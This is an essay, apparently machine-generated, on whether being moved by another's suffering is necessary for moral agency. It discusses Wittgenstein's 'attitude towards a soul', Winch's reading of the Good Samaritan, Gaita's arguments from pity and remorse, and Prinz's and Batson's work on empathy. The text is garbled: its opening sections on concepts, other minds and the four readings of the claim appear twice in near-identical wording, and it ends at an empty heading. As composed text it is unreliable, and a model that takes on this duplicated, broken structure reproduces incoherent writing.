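# Being Moved by Another's Suffering and the Standing of a Moral Agent

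## The question and the concepts it needs

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. Adult humans are the standard example. Storms and toddlers can do damage but are not moral agents, and philosophers disagree about what distinguishes moral agents from other things. Peter Winch, Raimond Gaita and Stanley Cavell developed one answer, in different ways, from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. On their view, being moved by other people is central to moral agency. People recognize others as fellow beings by responding to their pain and danger, and someone incapable of such responses would lack part of what makes a moral agent. One rival view is that people must know that others have minds before they can respond to them. Another is that the capacity to reason makes someone a moral agent, whatever they feel.

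Suppose a stranger is drowning in a river and three people walk by. The first sees him, feels horror on his behalf, and goes in after him. The second feels nothing, but she believes that people ought to save a life when they can, and she goes in just as quickly. The third sees the man and the lifebuoy beside the path, understands that the man will die, and walks on.

Most people would readily count the moved helper as a moral agent, though one can ask whether acting on a rush of feeling is acting for a reason. People disagree more about the dutiful helper. If moral agency depends on reason, she may be the clearest case of the three, since she helped without being prompted by feeling. If it requires being moved, she looks more like someone who follows a good rule without understanding its purpose. Nearly everyone would blame the man who walks on, and in doing so they would treat him as a moral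 agent, since people do not normally blame what they think could not have acted otherwise. But if it turned out that he had never felt anything at another person's pain, some would blame him more, while others would begin to wonder whether he understood what he was doing.

### Agents, patients and feelings

The term "moral agent" has several uses, some of which Semler (2025) collects in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. For Haksar, moral agents are those whom others expect to meet the demands of morality, while for Watson they are those who can act effectively and competently in moral matters. A man who could never be moved by another's suffering might fit Haksar's definition but not Watson's, because everyone expects him to help but his competence is in doubt. Semler defines a moral agent as an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for its actions, and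 this report uses the term in that sense. A sleeping surgeon is still a moral agent under this definition, because she keeps these capacities even when she isn't exercising them. Some writers on technology use "artificial moral agent" in a less demanding sense borrowed from software engineering, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that questions of responsibility do not arise for agents of that kind.

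A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and whose interests count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes such a being as mattering for its own sake. If an animal matters in this way, we have a reason, for its sake, not to make it suffer, whatever the consequences for anyone else. Paintings and cars are not moral patients because they have no interests, as *Moral Status* explains. The man in the river is both an agent and a patient. A baby in the river would be only a patient, but the case for rescuing the baby would be no weaker.

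"Being moved" here means responding to another's suffering or danger as something that matters, through feeling, attention and readiness to act. By that standard the dutiful helper is partly moved, since she attends to the man and acts at once, but she lacks the feeling.

Several related terms are easy to confuse with this one. Compassion is concern for another because they suffer. Older texts call it pity or sympathy, though the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume used "sympathy" for something closer to what psychologists now call affective empathy. Affective empathy is feeling something that matches or responds to another's feeling. Cognitive empathy is working out what another thinks or feels, and it doesn't require warmth. A skilled swindler is good at it, and presumably the man who walks on is too.

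Affective empathy and compassion can produce different emotions. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) defines empathy as feeling an emotion that one takes another person to have, and he gives the example of an addict who is euphoric after taking a drug. Someone who shares her feeling will feel joy, while someone who is concerned for her will worry. In personal distress, another's trouble simply makes the observer feel bad. A fourth passer-by might find the drowning so upsetting that he hurries off to avoid seeing it and helps no one.

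These distinctions affect how to read the evidence. The psychologist Daniel Batson, whose experiments on helping are among the best known, used "empathy" for feelings such as compassion and tenderness towards a person in need, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy explains. Prinz attacks empathy in the sense of sharing emotions, so he and Batson can both be largely right.

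A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The phenomenal part of pain, for example, is the way it hurts. Philosophers contrast this with access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available to memory, reasoning and other mental systems. Semler illustrates the difference with a philosophical zombie, an imaginary duplicate of a human being that has only access consciousness. It would scream and pull its hand from a hot stove but feel no pain. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, holds that such a being could not be a moral agent, because moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Semler argues that consciousness is not necessary for moral agency.

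### The problem of other minds

All three passers-by take it for granted that the man in the water has a mind, but philosophers have found it hard to explain how they know this. People usually know their own pain directly. On the traditional picture, they know another's pain only through what he says and does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* shows that this leaves room for both an everyday doubt (is he drowning or fooling about?) and a radical one (does anyone but me feel anything?). A. J. Ayer argued that telepathy would not help, because a pain that I came to share would then be my pain. John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that other people probably have feelings, because they have bodies like mine and behave as I do when I have feelings. Critics replied that this generalizes from a single case. Many philosophers now argue instead that minds are the best explanation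 of how other people behave, and some hold that one can simply see that a person is in pain. Others think the deeper problem is conceptual, and ask how anyone comes to think of other beings as having feelings at all. If knowledge of minds rests on inference, a passer-by is moved only after concluding that the man is suffering. Winch, Gaita and Cavell all doubt that order.

### Four readings of the claim

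"Being moved grounds moral agency" can mean at least four things, and evidence against one may not count against the others. The labels below come from Prinz, who asks in what sense empathy might be a precondition for moral judgment. He also considers whether empathy triggers each judgment and whether it justifies the judgments people make, but those two questions matter less for deciding what kind of being can act morally at all.

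| Reading | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental | People become moral agents only through being moved, normally in childhood | Someone who grew up without ever being moved and who nonetheless acts for moral reasons |
| Motivational | Being moved is what makes people act morally | People who regularly do right, at some cost to themselves, from another motive |
| Epistemic | Being moved shows people what matters | Someone who is never moved and who still picks out what matters as well as others do, in unfamiliar cases too |
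| Constitutive | Being moved is part of what moral concepts are, so nobody fully grasps cruelty or wrongness without it | Someone with a full grasp of these concepts and no capacity to be moved |

Prinz describes a child who would be a counterexample to the developmental claim. She hurts another child, and adults shout at her, send her to her room or take away a treat. She feels fear, sadness and shame, and later she copies the adults' outrage when somebody else misbehaves. She comes to associate harming people with bad feelings, without needing to think about her victim. This is a plausible account of how a child might learn to condemn harm. It is less clear whether she has learned to act for moral reasons or only to avoid trouble and scold others, and Passos-Ferreira disputes Prinz's view of moral development in *In defense of empathy*. The developmental claim is compatible with an adult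 who feels nothing, because the dutiful helper may have been tender-hearted as a child.

The weak claim about motivation is nearly beyond dispute, but the strong one faces problems. In one of Batson's experiments, participants watched another person receive electric shocks and could offer to take that person's place. Batson reasoned that if people help only to relieve their own discomfort, they should leave when leaving is easy. Participants whom he had led to feel for the victim tended to help even when they could easily leave. Critics have proposed other selfish explanations, such as a wish to avoid bad memories later, but the result is good evidence that compassion moves some people to help. It does not show that only compassion can do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, nothing in this research shows that empathy or sympathy is necessary for moral agency, and Prinz lists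 guilt, pride and outrage among the other emotions that get people to act.

The epistemic claim faces two objections. The first is that being moved is dispensable. If my careless remark hurts you, I may notice because I feel your hurt, but you could also just tell me, and Prinz sees no reason why I should not then regret the remark. The second is that being moved is unreliable. Batson and his colleagues found that people who felt for one particular patient gave her a higher priority for treatment than fairness allowed. The second objection is weaker as an argument against necessity, since eyesight also misleads people, yet they would not learn much about color without it. To refute the epistemic claim, one would have to show that testimony and inference can fully replace being moved, even for someone who has never been moved by anything.

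The constitutive claim is the most ambitious and the hardest to test. In one version, each moral judgment consists in a shared feeling. Prinz's counterexamples seem to me decisive enough to set that version aside. For example, an onlooker who approves of a generous act feels admiration, while the recipient feels gratitude and the giver feels kindness or pity, so the onlooker's feeling matches neither.

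## The question and the concepts it needs

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. Adult humans are the standard example. Storms and toddlers can do damage but are not moral agents, and philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. One view, which Peter Winch, Raimond Gaita and Stanley Cavell developed in different ways from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, makes being moved by other people central to moral agency. On this view, people recognize others as fellow beings by responding to their pain and danger, and someone incapable of such responses would lack part of what makes a moral agent. A rival view is that people must know that others have minds before they can respond to them. Another is that the capacity to reason makes someone a moral agent, whatever they feel.

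Suppose a stranger is drowning in a river and three people walk past. The first sees him, feels horror on his behalf and goes in after him. The second feels nothing, but she believes people should save a life when they can, and she goes in just as quickly. The third sees everything, including the lifebuoy beside the path, understands that the man will die, and walks on.

Most people would readily count the moved helper as a moral agent, though one can ask whether acting from a rush of feeling is acting for a reason. People disagree about the dutiful helper. If moral agency depends on reason, she may be the clearest example of the three, since she helped without being prompted by feeling. If it requires being moved, she seems more like someone who follows a good rule without understanding its point. Nearly everyone would blame the man who walks on, and in blaming him they already treat him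 as a moral agent. But if they learned that he had never felt anything at another person's pain, some would blame him more, while others would begin to wonder whether he understood what he was doing.

### Agents, patients and feelings

Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) collects several definitions of "moral agent". For Haksar, moral agents are those whom others expect to meet the demands of morality, while for Watson they are those who can act effectively and competently in moral matters. A man who could never be moved by another's suffering might fit Haksar's definition but not Watson's, because everyone expects him to help but his competence is in doubt. Semler's own definition, an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for its actions, covers both sides of the ordinary idea. It requires only the capacity to do these things, so a surgeon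 is still a moral agent while she sleeps. Some writers on technology use "artificial moral agent" in a weaker sense borrowed from software engineering, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that questions of responsibility do not arise for agents of that kind.

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and whose interests count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes such a being as mattering for its own sake. For example, we have a reason not to make an animal suffer for the animal's own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else. *Moral Status* explains that paintings and cars are not moral patients because they have no interests. The man in the river is both an agent and a patient. A baby in the river would be only a patient, but the case for rescue would be no weaker.

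"Being moved" means responding to another's suffering or danger as something that matters, in feeling, attention and readiness to act. By this definition the dutiful helper is partly moved, since she attends to the man and acts at once but lacks the feeling.

Several related terms are easy to confuse with being moved by another's suffering. Compassion is concern for another because they suffer. Older texts call it pity or sympathy, but the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume used "sympathy" for something closer to what psychologists now call affective empathy. Affective empathy is feeling something that matches or responds to another's feeling. Cognitive empathy is working out what another thinks or feels. It need not involve any warmth, since a good swindler has plenty of it, and presumably so does the man who walks on.

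Affective empathy and compassion can produce different feelings about the same person. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) defines empathy as feeling an emotion that one takes another person to have, and gives the example of an addict who is euphoric after taking a drug. Someone who shares her feeling will feel joy, while someone who is concerned for her will worry. Personal distress is another response, in which another's trouble simply makes the observer feel bad. A fourth passer-by might be so upset by the drowning that he hurries away to avoid seeing it instead of helping.

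These distinctions affect how to read the evidence. The psychologist Daniel Batson, who ran a long series of experiments on helping, used "empathy" for feelings such as compassion and tenderness towards a person in need, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy explains. Prinz argues against the sharing of emotions, so a finding in favor of "empathy" in Batson's sense does not directly answer him.

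A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when we feel pain. Philosophers distinguish this from access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available to memory, reasoning and other mental systems. Semler illustrates the difference with a philosophical zombie, an imaginary duplicate of a human being that has only access consciousness. It would scream and pull its hand from a hot stove but feel no pain. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, holds that such a being could not be a moral agent, because moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Semler, by contrast, argues that a moral agent need not be conscious.

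### The problem of other minds

All three passers-by take it for granted that the man in the water has a mind, but philosophers have found it difficult to say how they know. People usually know their own pain without working it out from evidence, but on the traditional picture they know another's pain only through what he says and does. This leaves room, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* makes clear, for an everyday doubt (is he drowning or fooling about?) and a radical one (does anyone else feel anything at all?). A. J. Ayer argued that telepathy would not help, because a pain that an observer came to share would then be the observer's own. John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that other people have feelings because they have bodies like his and behave as he does when he has feelings. Critics replied that this generalizes from a single case. Many philosophers now argue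 instead that minds are the best explanation of how other people behave, and some hold that one can simply see that a person is in pain. Others think the deeper problem is conceptual, and ask how anyone comes to think of other beings as having feelings at all. If knowledge of minds rests on inference, a passer-by must first conclude that the man is suffering and only then be moved. Winch, Gaita and Cavell all doubt that order.

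### Four readings of the claim

"Being moved grounds moral agency" can mean at least four things, and evidence against one may not count against the others. The labels in the table come from Prinz, who asks in what sense empathy might be a precondition for moral judgment. He also considers whether empathy triggers each judgment and whether it justifies people's judgments, but those two questions matter less for deciding what kind of being can act morally.

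| Reading | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental | People become moral agents only through being moved, normally in childhood | Someone who grew up without ever being moved and who nonetheless acts for moral reasons |
| Motivational | Being moved is what makes people act morally | People who regularly do right, at some cost to themselves, from another motive |
| Epistemic | Being moved shows people what matters | Someone who is never moved and who still picks out what matters as well as others do, in unfamiliar cases too |
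| Constitutive | Being moved is part of what moral concepts are, so nobody fully grasps cruelty or wrongness without it | Someone with a full grasp of these concepts and no capacity to be moved |

Prinz sketches how someone could develop in a way that would refute the developmental claim. A child hurts another child, and adults shout at her, send her to her room or take away a privilege. She feels fear, sadness and shame, and later she copies the adults' outrage when somebody else misbehaves. She comes to associate harming people with bad feelings, and she need hardly think about her victim to do so. This is a plausible account of how a child might learn to condemn harm, but it is less clear whether she has learned to act for moral reasons or only to avoid trouble and scold others. Passos-Ferreira's *In defense of empathy* takes up the dispute with Prinz on this point of moral development.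 In any case, the developmental claim is compatible with a dutiful helper who feels nothing as an adult but was tender-hearted as a child.

The weak claim about motivation is nearly beyond dispute, but the strong one faces difficulties. In one of Batson's experiments, participants watched another person receive electric shocks and could offer to take that person's place. Batson reasoned that if people help only to relieve their own discomfort, they should leave when leaving is easy. But participants he had led to feel for the victim were willing to help even when they could easily leave. Critics have proposed other selfish explanations, such as a wish to avoid bad memories later, but the result is good evidence that compassion moves some people to help. It does not show that only compassion can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing in Batson's research shows that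 empathy or sympathy is necessary for moral agency, and Prinz lists guilt, pride and outrage among the other emotions that get people to act.

The epistemic claim faces two distinct objections. The first is that being moved is unnecessary. Suppose a man's careless remark hurts a friend. He may notice because he feels her hurt, but she could also just tell him, and Prinz sees no reason why he should not then reproach himself. The second is that being moved is unreliable. Batson and his colleagues found that people who felt for one particular patient gave her a higher priority for treatment than fairness allowed. That is a serious worry about relying on compassion, but it does little to show that anyone could manage without it. Eyesight also misleads people, but they would learn little about color without it. To refute the epistemic claim, one would have to show that testimony and inference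 can supply all the knowledge that being moved does, even to someone who has never been moved by anything.

The constitutive claim is the most ambitious and the hardest to test. One version holds that each moral judgment consists in a shared feeling, and Prinz gives strong counterexamples. An onlooker who approves of a generous act feels admiration, while the recipient feels gratitude and the giver feels kindness or pity. An onlooker can also be angry at a pickpocket whose victim hasn't yet noticed the theft and so isn't angry. Another version holds that nobody would have the concept of cruelty in a world where no one minded another's pain. The pickpocket case doesn't count against this version. A survey or an experiment wouldn't settle it alone either, because the two sides disagree about what it takes to fully grasp a concept. If a critic points to someone who talks fluently about cruelty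 but has never been moved by another's suffering, a defender can reply that this person knows the words but lacks the concept. If that reply is always available, nothing could refute the claim, so its defenders need an independent test of whether someone has grasped a moral concept. Semler suggests tests that don't mention feeling, such as whether someone can tell moral norms from mere conventions, but a defender of the constitutive claim will object that these leave out what is in dispute.

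### Conditions for agency and failures to respond

A condition is necessary for moral agency if nothing is a moral agent without it, and sufficient if anything that meets it is a moral agent. Being moved is probably not sufficient, and the serious disagreement is about whether it is necessary. The psychologist Martin Hoffman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, described very young children who try to comfort a crying child with the teddy bear they themselves find comforting. Such a child is moved, in a muddled way, but nobody holds her responsible for much.

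A condition can be both necessary and sufficient for agency and still may not be what agency consists in. Even if every animal with a heart had kidneys, and vice versa, having a heart would not consist in having kidneys. *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* (Eggers 2022) examines a similar inference, from the claim that emotions are necessary and sufficient for moral judgment to the claim that they constitute it. Prinz is among those who make this inference. He thinks morality rests on emotions such as anger and guilt, and objects only to giving empathy that role.

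It also matters whether a moral agent must be moved on a given occasion or only have the capacity to be moved. The dutiful helper felt nothing at the river that day. If she is a lifeguard worn out by years of rescues, she may still have that capacity, and her case shows only that someone can act well on an occasion without feeling. She is a counterexample to the claim that moral agents need the capacity only if she has never been able to feel for anyone. In that case, we have to ask where her principle came from and what she thinks it is for.

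A person who passes a drowning man without helping may have failed in different ways. He may not have noticed, perhaps because he mistook the waving arms for a greeting. He may have been unable to respond, either because he feels for the stranger but cannot swim, or because other people's suffering cannot move him. Or he may have refused, withholding a response he was able to give. Careless inattention can deserve blame too, but refusal is the clearest case of a moral agent acting badly. A refusal shows that a moral agent can turn away from suffering, which does not count against any theory of what agency requires. Theories differ on whether someone who cannot be moved by suffering is a moral agent at all.

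The early twentieth-century philosopher Max Scheler drew similar distinctions using the example of a crying child, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An adult may see the child's face without seeing distress in it, see the distress and remain indifferent, or see it and respond with feeling. Scheler's indifferent adult sees everything there is to see. Someone who holds that truly seeing another's suffering involves being moved by it must deny this, and must also say that the man who walked past the river did not see everything.

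## Wittgenstein, Winch and Gaita on recognizing a person

### Wittgenstein's remark

The idea that people respond to one another before they form any theory about other minds owes much to a few lines in the second part of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein starts with the ordinary statement "I believe that he is suffering" and asks whether he also believes that the man isn't an automaton, a machine that merely behaves like a person. The belief about suffering is easy to understand because people sometimes fake or hide pain, which leaves room for doubt and evidence. But it is peculiar to say that a friend "isn't an automaton", since it is hard to think of anyone who would learn something from it. At most, Wittgenstein says, the listener would learn that the friend always behaves like a human being and never like a machine.

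Wittgenstein then describes the relationship differently: "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul." He adds, "I am not of the *opinion* that he has a soul."

Säätelä, in *Human Beings and Automatons*, suggests that Wittgenstein may have been thinking of Mill, who wrote that he must believe other people to be either alive or automatons. Mill treated this as a question that evidence could settle, and answered it with his argument from analogy. Wittgenstein doubts that the question comes up in ordinary dealings with people. His use of the word "soul" doesn't commit him to anything immaterial. The German word *Seele* covers much of what English speakers call the mind, and in a later manuscript he wrote that he could just as well have spoken of an attitude towards a human.

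The same manuscript helps explain the contrast between attitude and opinion. Wittgenstein imagines learning in a physiology lesson that human beings are automatons. He could repeat the lesson, even about himself, and go on treating everybody as before. People usually state opinions in words, while attitudes show in how they act, for example in whether they answer someone or meet their eyes. As Säätelä points out, someone can drop an opinion and otherwise remain the same, but they could not stop responding to people as people without becoming a very different person. Wittgenstein also says "the attitude comes before the opinion". An opinion can be wrong, and he asks what an error would look like in an attitude.

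Wittgenstein says that someone alone in a room can imagine that other people are automatons going about their business in a kind of trance, but that this is hard to keep up in the street. Anyone who watches children playing and tells himself that their liveliness is mere mechanism will find that the words become meaningless or give him an uncanny feeling. Wittgenstein compares seeing people as automatons to seeing the crosspieces of a window as a swastika, which people can do for a moment, though they ordinarily just see a window.

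Norman Malcolm reported that Wittgenstein, in his lectures, described a tribe whose members regarded their slaves as automatons, although the slaves had human bodies and spoke their masters' language. If a slave screamed in agony, no master would look away in horror, any more than he would if a ceiling fell on a printing press. More information would not change the masters' minds, because they already know how the slaves behave. Säätelä doubts that anyone can fill in the details of this story and keep it intelligible. The masters presumably give orders, listen to reports and sometimes catch a slave lying, and it is unclear how they could do this with something they regarded as a machine.

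Säätelä denies that any of this means people have minds only because others treat them as if they did. People respond differently to a fly and to a stone, but their responses don't bring the fly to life. Wittgenstein's remark is about what it takes to have the concept of a person. It leaves open what to say when someone's attitude doesn't match the facts, as when people respond warmly to things that feel nothing.

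### Winch and the Good Samaritan

The British philosopher Peter Winch used Wittgenstein's words as the title of an essay, "Eine Einstellung zur Seele". *Ailments of the Soul* (Beran, 2024) explains the essay's central point, that beliefs and attitudes have different kinds of object. A man might say "I believe she is unhappy" about a colleague who smiles a lot, because his listener may have missed the signs. It is hard to imagine a similar conversation about whether she has a soul. The attitude towards her as a soul is part of the background that makes sense of particular beliefs about her.

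Winch also argued against the familiar division of moral thought into beliefs and attitudes. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson separated the two, so that two people could agree on all the facts about a man in pain and still feel differently about him. Hertzberg, in *Philosophy as the Art of Disagreement*, presents much of Winch's work as an attempt to undermine such divisions. On Winch's view, what people take a situation to be depends partly on how they engage with it, so the facts and the feelings cannot be separated so neatly.

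Wittgenstein gave a large role to what he called primitive reactions, which people have without reasoning first. When someone clutches his foot and groans, a bystander may bend down to look at it before she has thought about whether he is in pain. *Speaking Souls* (Kronqvist, 2023) describes how language grows out of such exchanges. When a child hurts herself and cries, adults comfort her and ask where it hurts, and she gradually learns to say that it hurts. She also sees other people wince and tries to help them, so she learns what pain is from their case as well as her own. Unlike the observer in Mill's argument, she never starts with private sensations and then wonders whether anyone else has them.

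In a later essay, "Who Is My Neighbour?", Winch applied these ideas to the parable of the Good Samaritan. Robbers have left a man wounded by the road. A priest passes him, and then a Levite, who also has religious duties, but a Samaritan stops to help. Winch imagines the Samaritan telling himself that a human being is in distress and that he has to go to his rescue.

According to Winch, the Samaritan differed from the priest and the Levite in how he responded to this particular man, and the difference shows most directly in the words "have to". The priest could say that in principle he ought to stop for the wounded, but he could not say "in principle I have to go to him" and mean what the Samaritan meant. Reconstructing the Samaritan's response as an argument with a hidden premise, such as "always help human beings in distress", misses this difference because, as Hertzberg explains, the priest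 and the Levite might accept the premise too. Nor would they have denied that the man was a human being in distress if someone had put it to them.

D. Z. Phillips (1992), Winch's best-known student, concludes in *My Neighbour and My Neighbours* that Wittgenstein's remark throws very little light on the Samaritan's reaction. One reason to share his doubt is that the priest and the Levite did not mistake the wounded man for a machine. If he had called out, they would have understood him, and they might have walked faster because they understood. All three travelers had an attitude towards a soul in Wittgenstein's basic sense, but only the Samaritan stopped. The man who walked past the river had this attitude too, and did not stop either.

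The word "attitude" covers two things that Winch treats as closely related. One is the minimal attitude that nearly everyone has towards nearly everyone, which makes it possible to insult people as well as to help them. The other is the Samaritan's readiness to act. Winch makes a good case that people who accept the same description of a situation can see it differently, and Cavell would say that the priest failed to acknowledge what he knew. But the parable gives no reason to think that the priest was not a moral agent, and its listeners treat him as one when they blame him.

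### Gaita's argument from pity

A stronger claim about agency needs an argument that connects pity with understanding, and Raimond Gaita supplies one. Gaita, in *A Common Humanity*, bases the common understanding between people on shared feelings such as grief, love and remorse, and thinks that the language of individual rights is too empty for the purpose. His argument about pity runs roughly as follows:

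1. People naturally react to another's pain in certain ways. For instance, someone who binds a man's wounds will look into his face.
2. Such reactions shape the concept of pain, and with it people's sense of what they pity, which is a human being in pain.
3. Pity is therefore part of understanding what it means to suffer.
4. Someone who never responds in this way lacks part of the concept of suffering.

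A mechanic mending a tire looks only at the tire, but a nurse dressing a cut also glances at the man's face to see whether she is hurting him. She does this without first concluding that he has sensations. Gaita thinks that if people detached the word "pain" from all such responses, they would no longer have the same concept.

Gaita looks at how people describe the absence of pity to show that pity has a special place in the concept. Someone who sees another person suffering and says "What is it to me?" is callous. Gaita claims that pity sets the standard for such descriptions, whether or not people also hold a moral belief about how one should respond. Lars Hertzberg, a Finnish philosopher sympathetic to Gaita, adds in *Gaita On Recognizing The Human* (2011) that the question whether someone is cruel or callous normally arises only if that person can see certain human expressions as calling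 for pity.

Tarasenko-Struc, in *An Attitude towards a Soul—and Its Corruptions*, distinguishes two models of recognizing a person. On the classification model, recognizing a person is like recognizing a tree. The observer forms a belief about what sort of thing is in front of her, and any concern comes afterwards. On the engagement model, which he finds in Gaita, recognizing a person consists in, or at least rests on, responding to that person's point of view with feeling and readiness to act. *Gaita 3* (2023), a blog post on Gaita's ethics, quotes his similar claim that one cannot say what it is to know that another person is in pain without mentioning certain dispositions to feel. Gaita thus comes close to concluding that someone with no such dispositions would lack part of this knowledge.

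### The nun, the grieving mother and the soldier

Gaita relies on examples as much as on argument, and the best known comes from his own life. As a student in the 1960s he worked on a psychiatric ward whose patients the staff judged incurable. The patients' friends and families had stopped visiting long ago, and psychiatrists and nurses often treated them brutishly. A few psychiatrists worked devotedly for them and spoke of their inalienable dignity. When a nun came to the ward one day, the way she spoke to the patients, her facial expressions and the way she moved made Gaita realize that even these psychiatrists were condescending, and that he had been too.

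The psychiatrists sincerely professed the right beliefs about the patients, so stated principles would not have distinguished them from the nun. Hertzberg suspects that it never occurred to her that the patients might be anything but her equals. He also warns against imagining her as endlessly gentle. She may have shown anger or frustration with the patients, and her openness with them may have been part of what set her apart.

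Gaita says that the nun's behavior revealed the patients to be the equals of those who wanted to help them. Cordner (2025), in *Raimond Gaita's Nun and Unconditional Love*, thinks this description misses what happened to Gaita. It suggests that he already knew what he and his colleagues were worth and then discovered that the patients were worth as much. But the patients may really have lost the capacity for work, friendship and the other things that usually give a life its sense. If the nun was right about them, nobody's deepest worth depends on those things, and Gaita had to revise his understanding of himself as well.

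The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected in 2005 to Gaita's view that love reveals a person's worth. On that view, he argued, people seem to confer moral status on one another by caring, so a patient whom nobody cares about would lack it. Cordner replies that McMahan allows only two possibilities, that caring creates a person's worth or that some objective feature of the person does. A child who feels loved simply because he exists doesn't experience his mother's love as creating his worth, or as a reward for his qualities. This convincingly describes what it is like to feel loved, but it does less to show that the love is accurate. To show that, Gaita would need some way to tell whether someone who loves a person sees him clearly or idealizes him.

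Gaita's second case is a failure of recognition. M, an acquaintance who had recently lost a child, was watching a documentary about the Vietnam War that showed Vietnamese women grieving for children killed in bombing raids. At first she responded as if she and they shared an affliction, but her sympathy soon cooled. "But it is different for them," she said. "They can simply have more." Gaita took her to mean that these women could replace a dead child more or less as people replace a dead pet.

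M accepts that the women are suffering, since she can see it on the screen, but she cannot take seriously the idea that their grief goes as deep as hers. Gaita says that racists of this kind put other people's inner lives in inverted commas, so that "we" grieve but "they" only "grieve". As Hertzberg notes, this helps to explain why such prejudice can withstand so much evidence. If M saw more footage of weeping mothers, she could put their grief in inverted commas too.

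Tarasenko-Struc argues that M's feelings can be at fault even if her beliefs are not, and that this fault is still a failure to see something. He imagines a variant of M who has absorbed no stereotypes and holds no racist beliefs, but who finds Vietnamese people so unfamiliar in looks or speech that she cannot enter into what they feel. In his view, she fails to see the mothers' capacity to love and grieve as deeply as she does. She could answer a questionnaire about Vietnamese mothers correctly, just as the priest could answer one about the wounded, and still feel that their loss was unlike her own. This is a reply to a critic who might say that she merely lacks a true belief about them.

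M is a poor example of someone who lacks the concept of suffering, though. She knows what it is to lose a child, and her first response to the film was sympathy. She can be moved, but she does not let certain people move her as others do.

George Orwell moved in the opposite direction. During the Spanish Civil War he found himself unable to shoot a fascist soldier who was running while holding up his trousers. The fact that the man was no immediate threat doesn't seem enough to explain this, since soldiers shoot people who are no immediate threat. Orwell had known all along that the enemy were human beings, but the sight of the man struggling with his trousers seems to have made this vivid to him. Hertzberg finds this the easiest of Gaita's cases to identify with, because many people have had another person suddenly become real to them in a less dangerous setting.

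### Remorse

Pity is a response to another's suffering, and remorse is a response to having caused it. Suppose a driver looks down at her phone and kills a cyclist. She may be afraid of prison, ashamed in front of her neighbors and angry with herself for breaking a rule she believes in. For Gaita, none of this is remorse, because none of it is about the man she killed. Gaita complains that standard moral theories explain wrongdoing by principles or values and neglect the victim. When the driver feels remorse, she thinks of the cyclist and asks herself, "What have I done? How could I have done it?"

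These are strange questions for the driver to ask, since she already knew that phones are distracting and that cars kill people. Gaita takes bewilderment like hers as some support for the idea that people are often only partly aware of good and evil. He adds, in words that Hertzberg quotes, that even a full understanding "waxes and wanes". If he is right, remorse is both a painful feeling about what one has done and a way of coming to understand it.

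Remorse also connects being moved with answering for one's actions, which is part of moral agency. A man whom nobody's suffering could move might still apologize, accept his punishment and resolve to obey the rule next time, but he could not feel remorse in Gaita's sense. This raises some difficulty for Prinz's example of the man who reproaches himself after his friend tells him that his careless remark hurt her. Gaita could ask what the man reproaches himself for. If it pains him that she is hurt, then she has moved him, and her telling him was only how he found out. Prinz can accept this, because he denies only that the man must share her feeling. But the example does not show that someone could do without any concern for her.

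Robert Sparrow uses Gaita's work to argue against the idea of moral machines, and it matters for his argument whether a responsible agent must be capable of remorse. Families and courts hold people responsible without first establishing that they can feel remorse. They often treat a lack of remorse as making things worse, which would be odd if that lack showed there was nobody to blame.

### From the community to the individual

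Gaita's argument is strongest when it is about a community. A people who never comforted anyone, winced at a wound or asked where it hurt might still have a word for the condition in which bodies writhe and cry out. But the word probably wouldn't mean what "pain" means, because it would play so little part in how they lived with one another.

It does not follow that every speaker in an ordinary community must have these responses. Banknotes are money only because people in general accept them, but a hermit who refuses to touch them can still know what a banknote is. Even if our concept depends on pity, a further argument is needed to show that each person who has the concept feels pity, and the example of the bandaged wound does not supply it.

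Humor may be a closer comparison than money. A man who has never found anything funny could still learn from other people's laughter that puns and pratfalls are supposed to be funny. He could avoid joking at funerals and even write a decent essay on comedy. He has much of the concept of the funny, but he depends on other people for the rest, since he would probably have to wait for somebody else to laugh at a new joke before he could tell it was funny.

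Someone who has never been moved by suffering may borrow in the same way, calling familiar acts cruel because other people already have. He might not see, until someone told him, why it would be cruel to give away a dead child's toys without asking her mother. If he did as well as other people in new cases like this one, it would be hard to say what his understanding lacked apart from the feeling itself.

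Kronqvist points out a related confusion between a logical point and a psychological or anthropological explanation. The logical point is that words like "pain" get their sense from ways of speaking and reacting. The explanation, which she rejects, is that these words have meaning because enough people happen to have the right reactions. If Gaita's point is purely logical, it does not imply anything about what any particular speaker must feel.

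In an early essay, "Moral Integrity", Winch wrote that the moral perspectives open to a person depend on the language available to him. Hertzberg thinks this is too simple, because people who share a language may "inhabit different parts of it" and use the same words in a different spirit. A defender of Gaita therefore cannot infer what someone understands from the language he grew up with, and a critic cannot assume that a man who talks fluently about cruelty understands it as well as his neighbors do.

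The difference between being moved on a given occasion and having the capacity to be moved matters here too. Tarasenko-Struc distinguishes two versions of Gaita's view. In the weaker one, recognizing someone requires certain dispositions to feel and act, while in the stronger one, recognition consists in those dispositions becoming active. The weaker version is more plausible, since the worn-out lifeguard surely recognizes the man in the water as a person even on a day when she feels nothing for him.

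The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one it reaches: a person who had no such responses would depend on other people's for part of his understanding of suffering. That is a limitation, but it need not disqualify him as a moral agent. Most people understand the loss of a child only secondhand, and they can still treat bereaved parents well. They do, however, have other griefs of their own to draw on, which someone who had never been moved would lack.

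### Cruelty, species and sharp lines

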